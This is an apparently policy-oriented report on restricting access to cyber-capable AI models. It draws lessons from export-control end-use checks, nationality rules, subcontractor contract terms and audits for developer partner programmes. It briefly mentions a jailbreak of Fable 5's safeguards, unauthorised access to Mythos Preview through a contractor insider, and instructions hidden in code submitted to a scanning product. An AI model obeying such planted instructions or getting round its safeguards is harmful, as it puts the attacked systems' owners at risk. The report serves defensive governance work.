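Some governments can pressure their citizens abroad, for instance by threatening relatives at home. China's 2017 intelligence law also requires citizens to support the state's intelligence work. A developer can't investigate the family and finances of every user, but it can check citizenship from an identity document. A single leak to an intelligence service could be very damaging, so a rule that stopped only a few leaks might be worthwhile.

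Nationality is still a crude guide to who might help a foreign government. The deemed-export rule does not restrict a Chinese citizen with a green card, while the June order barred a Norwegian on a work visa. Neither would have affected an American whom a foreign intelligence service had bribed.

As an invented example, suppose a programme has 4,000 American users and 1,000 foreign nationals, and that each American has a 0.01% chance of leaking access in a year and each foreign national a 0.03% chance. On average, the Americans would cause 0.4 leaks a year and the foreign nationals 0.3. Banning all the foreign nationals would prevent about one leak every three years, and more than half of the expected leaks would remain.

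US rules on weapons technology offer a better model for some cases. Just Security describes a provision that lets certain organisations screen employees for "substantive contacts" with countries of concern, such as regular travel there or continuing business ties, instead of excluding them by nationality alone. Such screening addresses the actual risk more directly, but it takes longer and is more intrusive. The rules also include a policy of denying licences for Chinese nationals, so individual review isn't available to everyone.

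### Discrimination law and foreign talent

US law generally forbids employers from hiring or firing people based on citizenship status or national origin, but it allows citizenship requirements imposed by a law, regulation or government contract. A partner that followed a Commerce order would therefore have a good defence. A partner that chose on its own to hire only US citizens for its Mythos team would have a much weaker one, since even the deemed-export rule exempts permanent residents. In 2023 General Motors agreed to pay $365,000 after the Justice Department found that its export-compliance process had demanded unnecessary documents from permanent residents.

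Checking people's contacts raises legal problems too. In California, where most of the leading AI developers are based, an employer that commissions certain background reports must tell the employee what they cover and let the employee request a copy. Tom Lyons, of the counter-espionage organization 2430 Group, testified to the Senate that this can prevent foreign-influence checks, because a company wouldn't want to show its counterintelligence assessment to the person it suspects. Just Security suggests that the government could do the sensitive part of the check and send the company only a recommendation.

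A ban on foreign nationals would also deprive developers of many of their researchers. Just Security cites an estimate that in 2023 about 70% of leading AI researchers in the United States were foreign-born or had studied abroad. This figure overstates how many a ban would affect, because some are American citizens who studied abroad and others have since gained citizenship or green cards. Still, researchers who might suddenly lose access to their own work have a good reason to take a job elsewhere.

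### Harm to defenders and the experts' open letter

The June order quickly hurt defenders in allied countries. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) reports that Anthropic offered the EU access to Mythos in early June, after weeks of negotiation, and that the EU lost it within days. Legion LegalTech, an American company with staff in Canada, sued the government on 23 June, arguing that the order exceeded the government's legal authority. CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma* warns that very strict controls encourage buyers to switch to other suppliers, even inferior ones.

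Alex Stamos, formerly Facebook's security chief, organised the *Open Letter on Transparent AI Cyber Protections* (2026), which asked the government to lift the controls. Nearly 150 security leaders had signed by 16 June, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). They argued that the jailbreak only made Fable 5 judge whether code was insecure, which any model must do to write secure code, and that other models, including a Chinese one, could do the same. They also wanted any future rules to be based on scientific tests, to be made through a public process, and to give companies time to fix problems.

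Officials mostly defended the order by describing Anthropic's conduct and their own assessment of the risk. This defense didn't answer the claim that other models could do the same. Kessler expected more rules on frontier models but told the July hearing that he didn't think more regulation "equates to more national security". Christakis, an outside commentator, wrote in *The Anthropic episode* that the order might reflect a legitimate security concern or might be disproportionate, but he rejected the idea that it was a deliberate "kill switch" against Europe.

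The letter's argument works better for Mythos 5 than for Fable 5. If Fable 5 gave attackers nothing they couldn't get from other models, defenders could also have used those models for 18 days without losing much. But vetted defenders used Mythos 5 because it had fewer safeguards. A way around Fable's safeguards was no reason to take Mythos from them, although officials had separate worries about partners such as SK Telecom.

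## What end-use checks in export control can teach

Checks on ownership and nationality mostly happen before anyone uses a restricted model. Export-control agencies also try to find out what buyers do with a controlled item after they receive it. Their main tool is the end-use check, in which an official visits the buyer before or after the export. The US government carries out about 2,000 a year, and recent audits show in detail where they go wrong.

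The Commerce Department, through BIS, covers dual-use items such as advanced chips, which have both civilian and military uses. The State Department covers commercial exports of weapons.

### What buyers promise

US export controls follow a dual-use item after it leaves the country. A company in Malaysia that buys a controlled American chip may need a US licence to send it on to China (a re-export) or, in some cases, to hand it to another company in Malaysia (an in-country transfer). Access to a restricted AI model can leak in either way, since a partner can lend a login to a subsidiary abroad or to a contractor in the same building.

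Agencies often ask for an end-user statement as well, in which the buyer declares who will use the item and for what. The German government's report on arms exports in 2025, published by the Bundestag, sets out strict terms for small arms going to countries outside the EU, NATO and a few close allies. The recipient must promise not to re-export the weapons, or pass them to another user inside the country, without Germany's consent. It must also agree before the export to let German inspectors visit later, and it usually has to destroy any weapons that the new ones replace.

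The duty to destroy old weapons has a useful equivalent for AI. When a developer moves a partner to a newer restricted model, it can require the partner to cancel its old keys first, so that nobody can use a forgotten login to reach the new model.

A buyer's promise not to pass an item on makes the rule clear, and breaking it gives the seller a good reason to stop supplying. But the promise can't stop the buyer from passing the item on.

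### How an inspection works

A pre-licence check takes place before the export and tests whether the buyer is real and suitable. A post-shipment verification takes place afterwards and tests whether the item is where it should be. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General (2026), in an audit of how BIS enforces controls on Russia and Belarus, describes five steps:

1. An analyst searches shipping records, licences and intelligence reports for risky shipments or buyers, and proposes a check.
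2. The analyst notifies the foreign government or the company, and an officer arranges the visit with the US embassy.
3. The officer visits the buyer, looks for the item and collects evidence.
4. The analyst records the result and recommends a rating, and a supervisor makes the final decision.
5. If the result is bad, the analyst adds the buyer to a watch list and starts any further action.

BIS gives each end-use check one of three ratings. "Favorable" means the buyer is following the rules, and "unfavorable" means the officer found signs of a breach, such as an item that had gone to someone else. "Unverified" means the officer couldn't complete the check, perhaps because nobody could find the company. In subjective logic, an unfavorable result adds disbelief, while an unverified one leaves uncertainty.

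The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) completed 1,840 end-use checks in 73 countries in the fiscal year that ended in September 2025, according to its *Annual Report to Congress*. Only 54 took place before shipment. BIS handled about 30,500 licence applications in calendar year 2025, so it decides most of them without visiting the buyer.

Export control officers, whom BIS stations at embassies and consulates, carried out about 88% of the checks in 2025. In fiscal years 2022 and 2023, BIS had only 11 officers and one analyst, in 10 places, and ran 2,988 checks over the two years. If those 12 people carried out the same share of checks as in 2025, they each averaged about 110 a year.

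The Bureau of Industry and Security requested $239 million for defence-related work, about twice the 2024 figure, in its *BIS FY2026 Congressional Budget Submission* (2025). It called end-use checks a critical part of that work, though the money would also pay for licence reviews and other enforcement.

### Weapons checks in the United States and Switzerland

The State Department runs end-use checks on weapons exports through a programme called Blue Lantern. It can check a buyer before approving a licence, between approval and shipment, or after delivery. According to the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, the department started checks on more than 390 exports or proposed exports in 82 countries in fiscal year 2025. It closed over 350 cases and rated 27% of them unfavourable.

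The most common reason, in 55 cases, was that the buyer refused to cooperate. In 29 cases the department had damaging information about a foreign company or considered it unreliable, and in 20 it couldn't confirm that the buyer had ordered or received the goods. In nine cases it couldn't confirm that the foreign company existed.

Switzerland runs a much smaller programme. Since November 2012 it has been able to grant arms export licences on the condition that it may carry out inspections. In 2024 SECO, the Swiss economic affairs secretariat, carried out inspections in six countries: Bangladesh, Malta, Croatia, Serbia, Cyprus and India.

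A right to inspect doesn't guarantee inspectors will see everything. Swissinfo's *Jordan rebuffs Swiss arms control inspectors* reports that in February 2025 Jordan refused to show a Swiss team some of the weapons it had bought, and that the team could find no trace of others. Switzerland's parliament has since relaxed the law so that buyers don't always have to promise to keep the weapons, and without that promise Switzerland would also lose the right to inspect. Opponents collected 75,000 signatures to force a national vote on the change.

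### Why the failure rates look so high

Agencies choose most of their targets because something looks suspicious. The State Department compares the names on licence applications with a watch list of about 295,000 entities. In fiscal year 2025 it reviewed 173,514 possible matches, or roughly 440 for each end-use check it started. BIS analysts look for dual-use goods that an enemy's army would want, and for countries that smugglers often send them through.

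| Programme | Fiscal year | Checks | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| BIS, cases related to Russia or Belarus | 2022 | 174 | 1% unfavourable, 17% unverified |
| BIS, cases related to Russia or Belarus | 2023 | 502 | 7% unfavourable, 13% unverified |
| Blue Lantern | 2024 | 341 closed | More than a third unfavourable |
| Blue Lantern | 2025 | Over 350 closed | 27% unfavourable |

The two programmes define failure differently. BIS may rate a buyer who won't cooperate as unverified, but the State Department counts a refusal as unfavourable. The better comparison with Blue Lantern's 27% is therefore the combined BIS figure, which was just under 20% over the two years.

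Neither figure is a failure rate for all exports. Suppose an agency checks the 50 most suspicious of 1,000 shipments and finds that 10 were diverted, a failure rate of 20%. If 1% of the other 950 were also diverted, the rate for all 1,000 is about 2%. The agency has also missed nearly half of the diverted shipments, because they were among the 950 it didn't check.

For the same reason, a change in the rate is hard to interpret. Blue Lantern's rate could have fallen because buyers behaved better or because officials chose their targets less well. Regional figures are even less reliable. The unfavourable share in South and Central Asia rose from about 17% to 50% in a year, but the region accounted for only 4% of new checks, or about 16, so a few cases could explain most of the change.

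BIS argued that its 20% figure showed the checks were effective. The figure does suggest that analysts can recognise a risky buyer, but BIS could estimate how many they missed only by also checking some shipments at random.

### What happens when a government blocks a check

US officers need the Chinese government's agreement to visit a factory in China, and for years its delays left many checks unfinished. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) puts companies it couldn't verify on the Unverified List. Its *Revisions to the Unverified List* (2022) added 31 Chinese organisations, including the memory-chip maker Yangtze Memory Technologies and several universities.

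A company on the Unverified List can still buy American goods, but exporters face extra requirements when selling to it. They cannot use licence exceptions, which normally let them ship some controlled goods without applying for a licence. Before shipping goods that need no licence, they must get a signed statement from the company. They must also report every shipment to it of physical goods covered by the export rules.

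Akin's *BIS Announces Significant Changes to How It Administers Unverified and Entity Lists* describes the deadlines BIS added in October 2022. If a check is still incomplete 60 days after BIS requests it, BIS puts the company on the Unverified List. If the host government continues to block the check for another 60 days, BIS starts the process of moving the company to the much stricter Entity List.

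The deadlines seem to have worked, at least at first. BIS approved 62 post-shipment checks in China and Hong Kong in fiscal year 2022 and 238 in fiscal year 2023, which began just before the new policy. It also removed 27 organisations from the Unverified List after verifying them, according to *US Commerce Department Adds Dozens of High Tech Chinese Companies to Entity List*. Other changes may have contributed to the increase, but Chinese officials had a new reason to cooperate because delays would hurt their own companies.

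The policy is harsh on a company that wants to cooperate but whose government won't let it. BIS accepted this openly, writing that a company may pose a significant risk through circumstances "outside of its own control". The case against a partner that can't keep usage records is similar, because even if the partner is honest, the developer can't confirm it.

A deadline also depends on a believable penalty for missing it. CSIS's *Entity List Additions Cool to Their Slowest Pace Since 2008* (2026) found that BIS added names to the Entity List every 35 days on average between 2018 and 2024. BIS added none between October 2025 and late June 2026. A government that noticed the pause would have had less reason to let inspectors in.

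### What the auditors found

Two audits in 2026 found that BIS often failed to finish checks it had started. The audit on China (Commerce Department Office of Inspector General, 2026) reviewed all 642 post-shipment checks that BIS had approved for China and Hong Kong over five years. The United States sent about 9.3 million exports there in that time, so BIS approved a check on roughly one in 14,600.

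That ratio understates the coverage. In its reply to the audit on Russia, BIS pointed out that most American exports fall outside its authority and that many, such as farm products, pose little risk. But it rejected the auditors' request to work out how many checks would be enough, arguing that a target would encourage staff to rush. The auditors replied that BIS already sets yearly targets for the number of checks.

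Of the 642 checks, 99 were still open in BIS's case system after months or years. Nobody had carried out 23 of them, which covered goods worth about $1.75 million. Analysts hadn't closed the other 76 on time, and half of those had been open for more than a year. In 13 cases, no analyst had put the buyer on the watch list, even though the buyer had failed the check or BIS couldn't verify it.

Managers learned about these cases only because of the audit. BIS's software couldn't alert them to overdue checks, so they had to open each file to find them. BIS disputed the conclusion that its enforcement was inadequate, arguing that checks are only one part of enforcement, but it accepted both of the auditors' recommendations.

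The audit on Russia and Belarus found problems with how analysts chose their targets. BIS has written guidelines for this, but most of the eight analysts didn't know about them or didn't use them. One searched shipments from the past 12 months, while another went back five years. None wrote a risk assessment. They searched millions of records largely by hand and with spreadsheets, which a senior BIS official compared to looking for a needle in a haystack.

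The case system also had no supporting documents for 111 of the 157 checks that the Office of Inspector General examined. When asked, analysts found documents for 79 of them, but for seven they couldn't find even the officer's trip report. Supervisors had often decided the final rating without seeing the photographs or shipping papers.

Buyers who failed end-use checks sometimes faced no consequences. Analysts never added 15 of the 94 unverified buyers to the watch list, and one addition took 706 days. BIS blamed the heavy workload when sanctions on Russia increased. That justifies a delay of weeks, but not one of nearly two years.

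The State Department has a similar problem with arms that the US government itself supplies to other governments. *U.S. Arms Transfers* (2025), a report by GAO, Congress's audit office, found that the Defense Department was tracking more than 150 possible violations as of February 2025. The State Department had reported three to Congress since 2019. GAO also found that State couldn't show it had decided whether most of the known incidents met the legal test for reporting. Some of the 150 may be trivial, but nobody can know that until State assesses them.

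### How AI chips reached China through other companies

In March 2026, US prosecutors charged three people with conspiring to send $2.5 billion worth of servers to China illegally. One of the accused, Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, co-founded Super Micro, the American company that made the servers, and sat on its board. BIS, which helped lead the investigation, called it the largest semiconductor smuggling case ever.

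The servers allegedly travelled through cut-out companies in Southeast Asia. A cut-out buys goods in its own name for a customer who wants to stay hidden. On paper, each sale goes to a buyer in a country that faces looser controls, and the cut-out then ships the goods on. Prosecutors still have to prove these allegations, but the method is simple enough that other smugglers could copy it.

More checks in China wouldn't have helped with the servers, because the paperwork named buyers elsewhere. An inspector would have had to pick the right buyer in Southeast Asia and visit after the servers had left, because in the first week they might all still have been in the warehouse. The proxy services that resell Claude hide their customers in much the same way.

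The charges also suggest that a seller's own staff can be part of the problem. A director of the company that makes the servers is well placed to reassure colleagues about a strange order. Similarly, the group that got into Mythos Preview had help from someone at a contractor for Anthropic.

Some intermediaries are shell companies. In one case from the audit on Russia, an officer tried to check a company that didn't answer, and the supposed final recipient had no premises in Hong Kong, where it was meant to be based. The officer recommended the company for the Unverified List, but nobody nominated it, which supervisors attributed to staff turnover. Even a prompt listing would have had limited effect, because the people behind a shell company can register another under a new name. Anthropic had the same problem with a proxy network that replaced each banned account.

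Governments deal with this partly by holding sellers responsible. In July 2025 BIS announced a $95 million penalty on Cadence Design Systems for supplying chip-design software and hardware to Chinese organisations on the Entity List. In February 2026 it announced a $252 million penalty on Applied Materials for exporting chipmaking equipment to a company on the same list. Penalties of this size give a seller a strong reason to ask who is behind the first buyer.

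### Trusted buyers and their reporting duties

The closest equivalent to a vetted AI partner is a Validated End-User, a buyer that BIS has approved in advance so that exporters can ship it agreed items without applying for a licence each time. The programme originally covered companies in China and India. The Federal Register's *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (2024) added a version for data centres in other countries where advanced AI chips require an export licence, except countries under a US arms embargo.

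When a data centre applies, it gives BIS a list of its current and potential customers, unless the law forbids sharing it. It also describes its links with any company on the main US restricted lists, how it controls employees' access, and how it manages the identities of its cloud tenants. Its government must give the United States assurances about safe use of the chips.

An approved data centre must report twice a year which chips it holds, how it uses its computing power and who its customers are. It must let US officials inspect its site and records, and BIS can require it to deny access to people who work for organisations or countries of concern. It can't pass the chips to anyone else in the country, and may move them only to another of its own approved sites.

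Anthropic, by contrast, doesn't ask partners for a customer list. Requesting one every six months would be reasonable for large consultancies, which already keep one for billing. A security firm whose clients insist on secrecy would find this harder, so the developer could instead accept the number of clients, their countries and their industries.

Withdrawing trusted status can be awkward for the government too. In September 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) removed the Chinese plants of Samsung, SK hynix and Intel from the programme, according to its announcement. Fortune (2025) cited an official estimate that replacing the two Korean companies' status would require about 1,000 more licences a year. That is only around 3% of BIS's workload, but a factory waiting for a part may have to stop production. Before the status ended on 31 December, the government gave both Korean companies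 an annual licence for 2026 (The Standard, *US approves Samsung SK Hynix chipmaking tool shipments to China for 2026*).

A developer could use the same kind of middle option between full access and none. It could let a partner it has doubts about keep the model for a fixed period, with fewer users and a review at the end.

### How model access differs from a shipped chip

| | Controlled goods | Hosted model |
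|---|---|---|
| What the seller can examine | A machine at an address | Accounts, keys and requests |
| How often | Usually never, sometimes once | With every request, if the developer keeps logs |
| What happens after misuse | The government has to find the goods and seize them | The developer can cancel the login at once |
| Who lets inspectors in | The buyer and often its government | The partner, if it has agreed to |
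| Who uses it | Usually the same site for years | Different people from one day to the next |

The developer is better off in several ways. BIS can't see a chip once it leaves the port and relies on 11 officers for end-use checks, whereas a developer handles every request to its model and can see whether an account is active. The developer can also stop misuse within minutes of finding it, which a chip exporter can't do. This advantage shrinks if a partner has zero data retention.

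Physical inspection is much less useful for checking API access than for checking hardware. An officer who finds a server in the right rack knows that nobody has shipped it to China, because it can be in only one place. But several people can have copies of the same API key, so a developer's inspector could watch an approved engineer use it in the partner's office and not find out that a contractor has a copy too.

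Governments also have trouble controlling intangible items, because it is much harder for a knowledgeable visitor to see who has read a file than to count machines. In another audit, which Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg summarised, the inspector general judged BIS's licence approvals for China adequate but found that BIS hadn't minimised the risk of unauthorised releases of technology and software.

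A developer also has no embassy to ask a minister to intervene if a partner in Jordan refuses to let the developer's staff in. It can't prosecute anyone either, whereas BIS investigations led to 65 criminal convictions in fiscal year 2025. A developer can mostly threaten to end access or sue for breach of contract. A lawsuit is little threat to a shell company with no assets, though losing access is still a serious threat to an honest partner that depends on the model.

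Occasional visits are not enough to track who is using a model, because users change too quickly. A chip plant keeps a machine for years, so one inspected in March is probably still there in September. But a consulting firm may add five people to a project on Monday and move three of them to another client by Friday. A six-month-old list of users would be nearly worthless, so the developer needs the partner to update it whenever someone joins or leaves.

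### What developers could borrow

The deadline is the most useful idea to borrow. If a partner can't explain who was behind a suspicious session by a fixed date, the developer could suspend the partner's access to the restricted model but not to the public one. BIS's two 60-day periods would be too slow, because open-weight models catch up within months and a 120-day process could last for most of the time in which the leaked access was valuable. A company with good records would need only a few working days to respond.

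Developers should also check some users at random, which BIS mostly doesn't do. They could pick sessions from their logs and ask the partner to show who ran each one and for which project. Careless partners would often discover that they didn't know, though a dishonest partner could make up an answer.

Random checks would also help estimate the missing leak rate. Suppose a programme has 5,000 logins and outsiders are using 1% of them. A random sample of 100 logins has about a 63% chance of including at least one of these, and a sample of 300 about 95%. If 300 checks found nothing, the developer could be fairly confident that the true share was below 1%, as long as each check would have recognised an outsider. The developer should still investigate suspicious accounts, because that finds more leaks for the same effort. But it should count the two kinds of check separately, or its figure, like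 BIS's 20%, won't be applicable to the whole programme.

The audits showed that BIS had rules for following up on bad results, but nobody noticed when staff didn't apply them. A developer can easily avoid this with software that assigns every open question an owner and a due date, and automatically restricts the account if the question is still open after that date.

Site visits are worthwhile for only a few partners. At about 110 visits per officer each year, two inspectors could visit 200 partners annually. A programme with 200,000 members would need about 1,800 inspectors, and most of their visits would find only approved people logging in. Visits make more sense for firms that serve many clients or share one login system across a large group, where an inspector can check how the firm separates its teams and removes people who leave. The developer needs the partner's agreement to a visit,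 which is much easier to get before granting access than after a leak.

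## Contract terms for subcontractors, client work and resale

The contract a partner accepts before receiving access is the natural place to agree to site visits. It can also specify who may use the model, what the partner may pass to clients and who pays after a leak. But a contract generally binds only the parties that agree to it. If a partner lends a login to a contractor, the developer can't sue the contractor for breaking terms the contractor never accepted.

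The developer can deal with a partner's contractor in three ways. It can hold the partner responsible for what the contractor does, require the partner to impose the same duties on the contractor, or deny the contractor access to the model until the contractor signs an agreement directly with the developer.

### Making the partner answer for others

Holding the partner responsible takes the least work. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, which apply to ordinary business customers, make the customer responsible for all activity under its account. The customer needs Anthropic's approval to resell the service and Anthropic's written consent to transfer the agreement to another company.

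For restricted models, developers also limit who may log in. OpenAI's trusted access addendum for organisations applies to a set of approved credentials: the organisation's ID, its API keys and the IDs of individual users. The customer may give access only to its own personnel who need it. Without OpenAI's written consent, it may not share the credentials with third parties, or share or sell "access to the capabilities" behind them. The second ban matters because a customer could keep its key secret and still run prompts for outsiders.

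For a restricted model, a duty to report incidents should start at suspicion rather than confirmation, because a company can spend weeks investigating before it confirms anything. OpenAI's addendum requires immediate notice once the customer reasonably suspects unauthorised use. Anthropic's *Claude Partner Network Agreement* allows 72 hours after a confirmed security incident affecting Anthropic's confidential information, though it covers companies that promote and support Claude and doesn't itself grant access to any model.

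The two developers also treat liability differently. Anthropic's commercial terms cap most of what either side can owe at the fees the customer paid in the previous 12 months. If a partner paid $300,000 in that period and a leak through its contractor cost Anthropic $2 million to investigate, Anthropic could recover at most $300,000. The cap doesn't apply when outsiders sue Anthropic over a customer's prohibited use, and the customer has to cover those claims. OpenAI's addendum removes the limits on the customer's liability.

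Unlimited liability probably makes a bank's lawyers read the rules more carefully. It means much less to a five-person testing firm, which can't pay a large judgment. The worst harm from a leak would also fall on strangers whose systems are attacked, and they would first have to show that the attacker used the model and identify whose login it was.

### Flow-down in defence contracts and EU data law

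A flow-down clause requires a partner to include the developer's terms in its own contracts with subcontractors. US defence contracting has one of the best-developed examples. The Defense Department's standard cybersecurity clause requires a contractor to protect sensitive unclassified information and to report cyber incidents to the department within 72 hours. The contractor must copy the clause into any subcontract that involves such information, changing only the names of the parties. The copied text includes this requirement, so each subcontractor must do the same with its own subcontractors.

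That fixed wording is a strength. The Government of Canada's *Security Obligations* (2020), a schedule for cloud suppliers, instead requires the supplier to pass its duties on to subcontractors "to the extent applicable". This is more flexible, but a supplier in a hurry could decide that very little applies.

Under the American clause, subcontractors also report incidents directly to the department, which saves time. If a subcontractor had 72 hours to tell the contractor, and the contractor had another 72 to tell the government, the government might not learn of an incident for six days. A developer could easily do the same by giving every subcontractor an address for reporting a lost key.

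EU data protection law handles a similar chain. A hospital that decides how to use its patients' data is a controller, a company that handles the data for it is a processor, and a firm that the processor hires to help is a sub-processor. Under Article 28 of the General Data Protection Regulation:

1. The processor needs the controller's written permission before it hires a sub-processor.
2. If the permission is general instead of naming one firm, the processor must announce each change so that the controller can object.
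3. The sub-processor's contract must contain the same data protection duties as the processor's.
4. If the sub-processor fails in those duties, the processor remains fully liable to the controller.

If the processor goes bankrupt or disappears, the European Commission's standard contract also lets the controller directly end the sub-processor's contract and tell the sub-processor to erase or return the data. A developer could ask for a similar right over unpatched findings, which might otherwise remain on a subcontractor's laptop long after the partner had closed.

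The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, advised in 2024 that controllers should have the names of all their sub-processors readily available, however long the chain. The EU rules therefore better address Christianson and Harbison's complaint that parties can be added without the truster's knowledge, while the American clause is better at getting news of an incident back to the top of the chain.

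Both systems exist because subcontractors need the information to do their work. A partner doesn't need to share its access to a hosted model, since the developer can open a separate account for each firm. Flow-down clauses are therefore most useful for the findings, which a partner does pass on. For the model itself, a developer can insist on a direct agreement, and Anthropic mostly does.

### Tiers and user limits in Anthropic's programme

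Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program has three tiers. The figures below come from Anthropic's help page.

| Tier | Who it is for | Approved users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Security teams, operators of critical infrastructure, independent researchers | No default limit | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Penetration testing firms and in-house teams that simulate attacks | Up to 75 | Two weeks, currently longer |
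| Specialized Access | Teams authorised to test systems such as power grids and interbank transfers | Up to 25 | None |

Individuals can apply only for Defense Access. Anthropic reviews every application for Specialized Access together with the US government.

If an organisation exceeds its user limit, all its workspaces lose the programme's access until it removes someone. Every administrator in the developer console counts as a user. Because the software counts accounts rather than people, a firm with 150 testers and 75 seats would obviously be tempted to share accounts, much like the hospital staff who borrowed passwords because they couldn't get their own in time.

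Approval doesn't carry over between organisation accounts, so a group whose four subsidiaries have separate accounts needs four applications. This is tedious for the group, but Anthropic learns each subsidiary's name and can refuse one without refusing all of them.

Anthropic is also more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers, because they are more likely to pass on or repurpose the model's capabilities. An earlier version of Anthropic's page gave other reasons for refusal, including the risk that someone diverts those capabilities or that a government compels access. These are sensible considerations, but Anthropic doesn't publish how it weighs them.

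### Managed services and products for clients

Every approval initially covers only internal use, which means security work on the organisation's own code, products and infrastructure, as well as bug bounty research it does independently. Work for customers is external use and needs a second approval for each service or product. Serving customers without that approval is grounds for removal from the programme.

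Anthropic divides external use by how close the customer gets to the model:

- In a **managed service**, the partner's own staff run the model and give the customer finished work, such as a report or patched code. A company officer has to sign off on the application.
- In a **constrained product**, customers use software that the partner built on the model, but they can't direct the model or see its raw output. Anthropic accepts these only for defensive work under Defense Access.
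- An **unconstrained product** is anything else that customers use, such as a chatbot that passes their prompts to the model. Anthropic doesn't yet accept applications for these.

Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) explains that the risk is greatest when a user can talk to the model directly and try to steer it towards harm, and that a tool that returns only a list of suggested patches gives the user no way to ask for an exploit.

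A constrained product can still leak something useful. An attacker could buy a code scanner, submit a widely used open-source program and learn where its flaws are. Even a patch reveals the flaw it fixes, as the tests of GLM-5.3 on Firefox's security fixes showed. A partner therefore has to check that customers own the code they submit or have permission to test it. It also has to prevent anyone from hiding instructions to the model in the code.

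Contract terms can also restrict findings too much. Project Glasswing originally limited what partners could tell others. In May, Representative Josh Gottheimer wrote to Anthropic that "no entity should be contractually restricted from warning others" about urgent risks (Quartz, 2026). Anthropic said the same day that it would let Mythos users share information about threats with others who might have similar vulnerabilities (Reuters, *Anthropic to let partners share Mythos cybersecurity findings with others*, 2026). Gottheimer was right, because if a bank finds a flaw in software that a hundred other banks use and keeps quiet, those banks remain exposed to any attacker who finds it. Wider sharing makes it harder to trace a finding that reaches an attacker, so a partner should record whom it told and when.

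### OpenAI's terms for trusted access

OpenAI draws a similar line between internal and external use. Its *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding* excludes "externally offered security services", so a testing firm can't use an ordinary approval for client work, even if only its own employees use the model.

Such a firm has to join OpenAI's separate scheme for client work. OpenAI's *Daybreak Defense Network* describes two routes, which resemble Anthropic's managed services and constrained products. In one, the partner's trained staff operate the model and give the customer the results. In the other, the partner builds the model into a product that returns selected outputs. CrowdStrike, for example, uses OpenAI's cyber models to help customers of its cloud security product decide which risks to deal with first.

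OpenAI publishes less detail than Anthropic about what partners must do. Its August announcement listed identity checks, agreed testing scopes, logging, monitoring and human oversight as safeguards that engagements "can include", depending on the work. The partners' private contracts may be stricter. OpenAI's published Daybreak terms set no general limit on user numbers like Anthropic's limits of 75 and 25, though the addendum covers only user IDs that OpenAI has approved.

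For government work, the addendum instead allows contractors, systems integrators and security vendors to use the government version, but only to support the approved government scope. This ties access to a purpose more than to an employer, which suits agencies that rely on contractors for much of their technical work. The restriction is harder to police, because a login looks the same whether the contractor is working for the agency or for another client.

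### A bank, a testing firm and a subcontractor

Suppose a bank hires a testing firm to attack its online banking system and report the weaknesses. The testing firm brings in a subcontractor that specialises in mobile apps, and the subcontractor wants to use Mythos 5.2. Anthropic's help page doesn't mention subcontractors, so we have to infer whether this one may use it from the rules on outside testers and client work.

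| Party | Must it apply? | What it may see |
|---|---|---|
| Bank | No, unless its own staff want to use the model | Finished findings that the testing firm's staff have reviewed |
| Testing firm | Yes, for Red Team Access and then for its managed service | Its own prompts and the model's raw output |
| Subcontractor, if it uses the model | Yes, in its own name, for both approvals | Its own prompts and raw output, for the part of the test it is doing |
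| Subcontractor, if it doesn't | No | Only the reviewed findings it needs |

The testing firm can't give the subcontractor's engineer one of its 75 seats as a shortcut, because the engineer is another company's employee. The firm may add only members of the team it named in its application, and in a managed service only its own staff may run the model. It is less clear whether the firm may add a freelancer who works only for it, on its laptops and under its supervision, so it should ask Anthropic first.

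The bank can't solve the problem by lending a seat on its own account either. Anthropic tells organisations that rely on outside testers to have the testing firm apply, and OpenAI forbids customers from sharing credentials with third parties without its written consent.

The subcontractor's own application doesn't quite fit Anthropic's description of a managed service, which is work on systems that the customer owns or operates. The subcontractor's customer is the testing firm, but the systems belong to the bank. The subcontractor should explain this in its application and attach the bank's written permission for the test. If the test also covers the bank's connection to an interbank transfer network, both firms may need Specialized Access for that part.

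Timing is a bigger obstacle. If Anthropic meets its target times, Red Team Access takes two weeks and the service approval takes about another week. A penetration test may last only two weeks, so a subcontractor that applies on the first day might not be approved until the work is over. For a single job, it is usually more practical for the testing firm's staff to run the model and give the subcontractor reviewed findings to confirm by hand. Firms that often work together should both apply well before they need the model.

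Even if the subcontractor never logs in, its contract with the testing firm should forbid it from passing on findings, require it to report a lost laptop to the firm and the bank immediately, and require it to delete its notes once the bank has fixed the flaws. Only the testing firm can impose these duties, because neither the bank nor Anthropic has a contract with the subcontractor in this arrangement.

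### Attested controls and audit rights

Before a partner joins the Cyber Verification Program, it attests that it has certain security controls. The developer can test some of the conditions on logins and devices itself. It has much more trouble verifying others, such as the background checks that the upper two tiers require, because the records are in the partner's personnel files.

Defence contracting shows how badly self-reported compliance can fail. For years, contractors largely vouched for their own compliance with the US Defense Department's security standard, and in 2019 the department's inspector general found that they didn't follow it consistently. One contractor, MORSECORP, reported a score of 104 on a scale from −203 to 110. An outside consultant later put the true score at −142. The company didn't correct its score for almost a year, and in 2025 it agreed to pay $4.6 million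 to settle the resulting fraud claims. Since November 2025 the department has been phasing in a certification scheme that requires many contractors, and subcontractors that handle the same kind of information, to hire an outside assessor.

Anthropic already lets an in-house team applying for Red Team Access support its application with a current security certificate or an independent auditor's report. These documents show that the team's company has a functioning security programme, but not who is using the model.

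The developer can also reserve the right to audit the partner itself. Anthropic's partner network agreement has a fairly standard audit clause. With reasonable notice, Anthropic or an auditor it appoints may examine the partner's relevant books and records, at Anthropic's expense, during the agreement and for a year afterwards. The partner has ten business days to cooperate. OpenAI's trusted access addendum has no audit clause, but OpenAI can demand more documents or assurances before it lets a customer continue.

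An audit right has little effect if the developer rarely uses it. If a developer with 200 partners audited ten of them a year, each could expect an audit about once every 20 years. Audits cost the developer money and annoy good customers, so it always has a reason to put one off. Advance notice also gives a careless partner time to tidy its records. Even when the records are intact, books and invoices seldom show who used the model.

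A narrower right to check individual sessions at random would be more useful than a right to full audits, because a developer could run hundreds of these checks a year for the price of a few audits. Anthropic's commercial terms already require customers to cooperate with reasonable requests for information about how they use the service, and a similar term would oblige partners to answer the checks.

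### Small firms and large vendors

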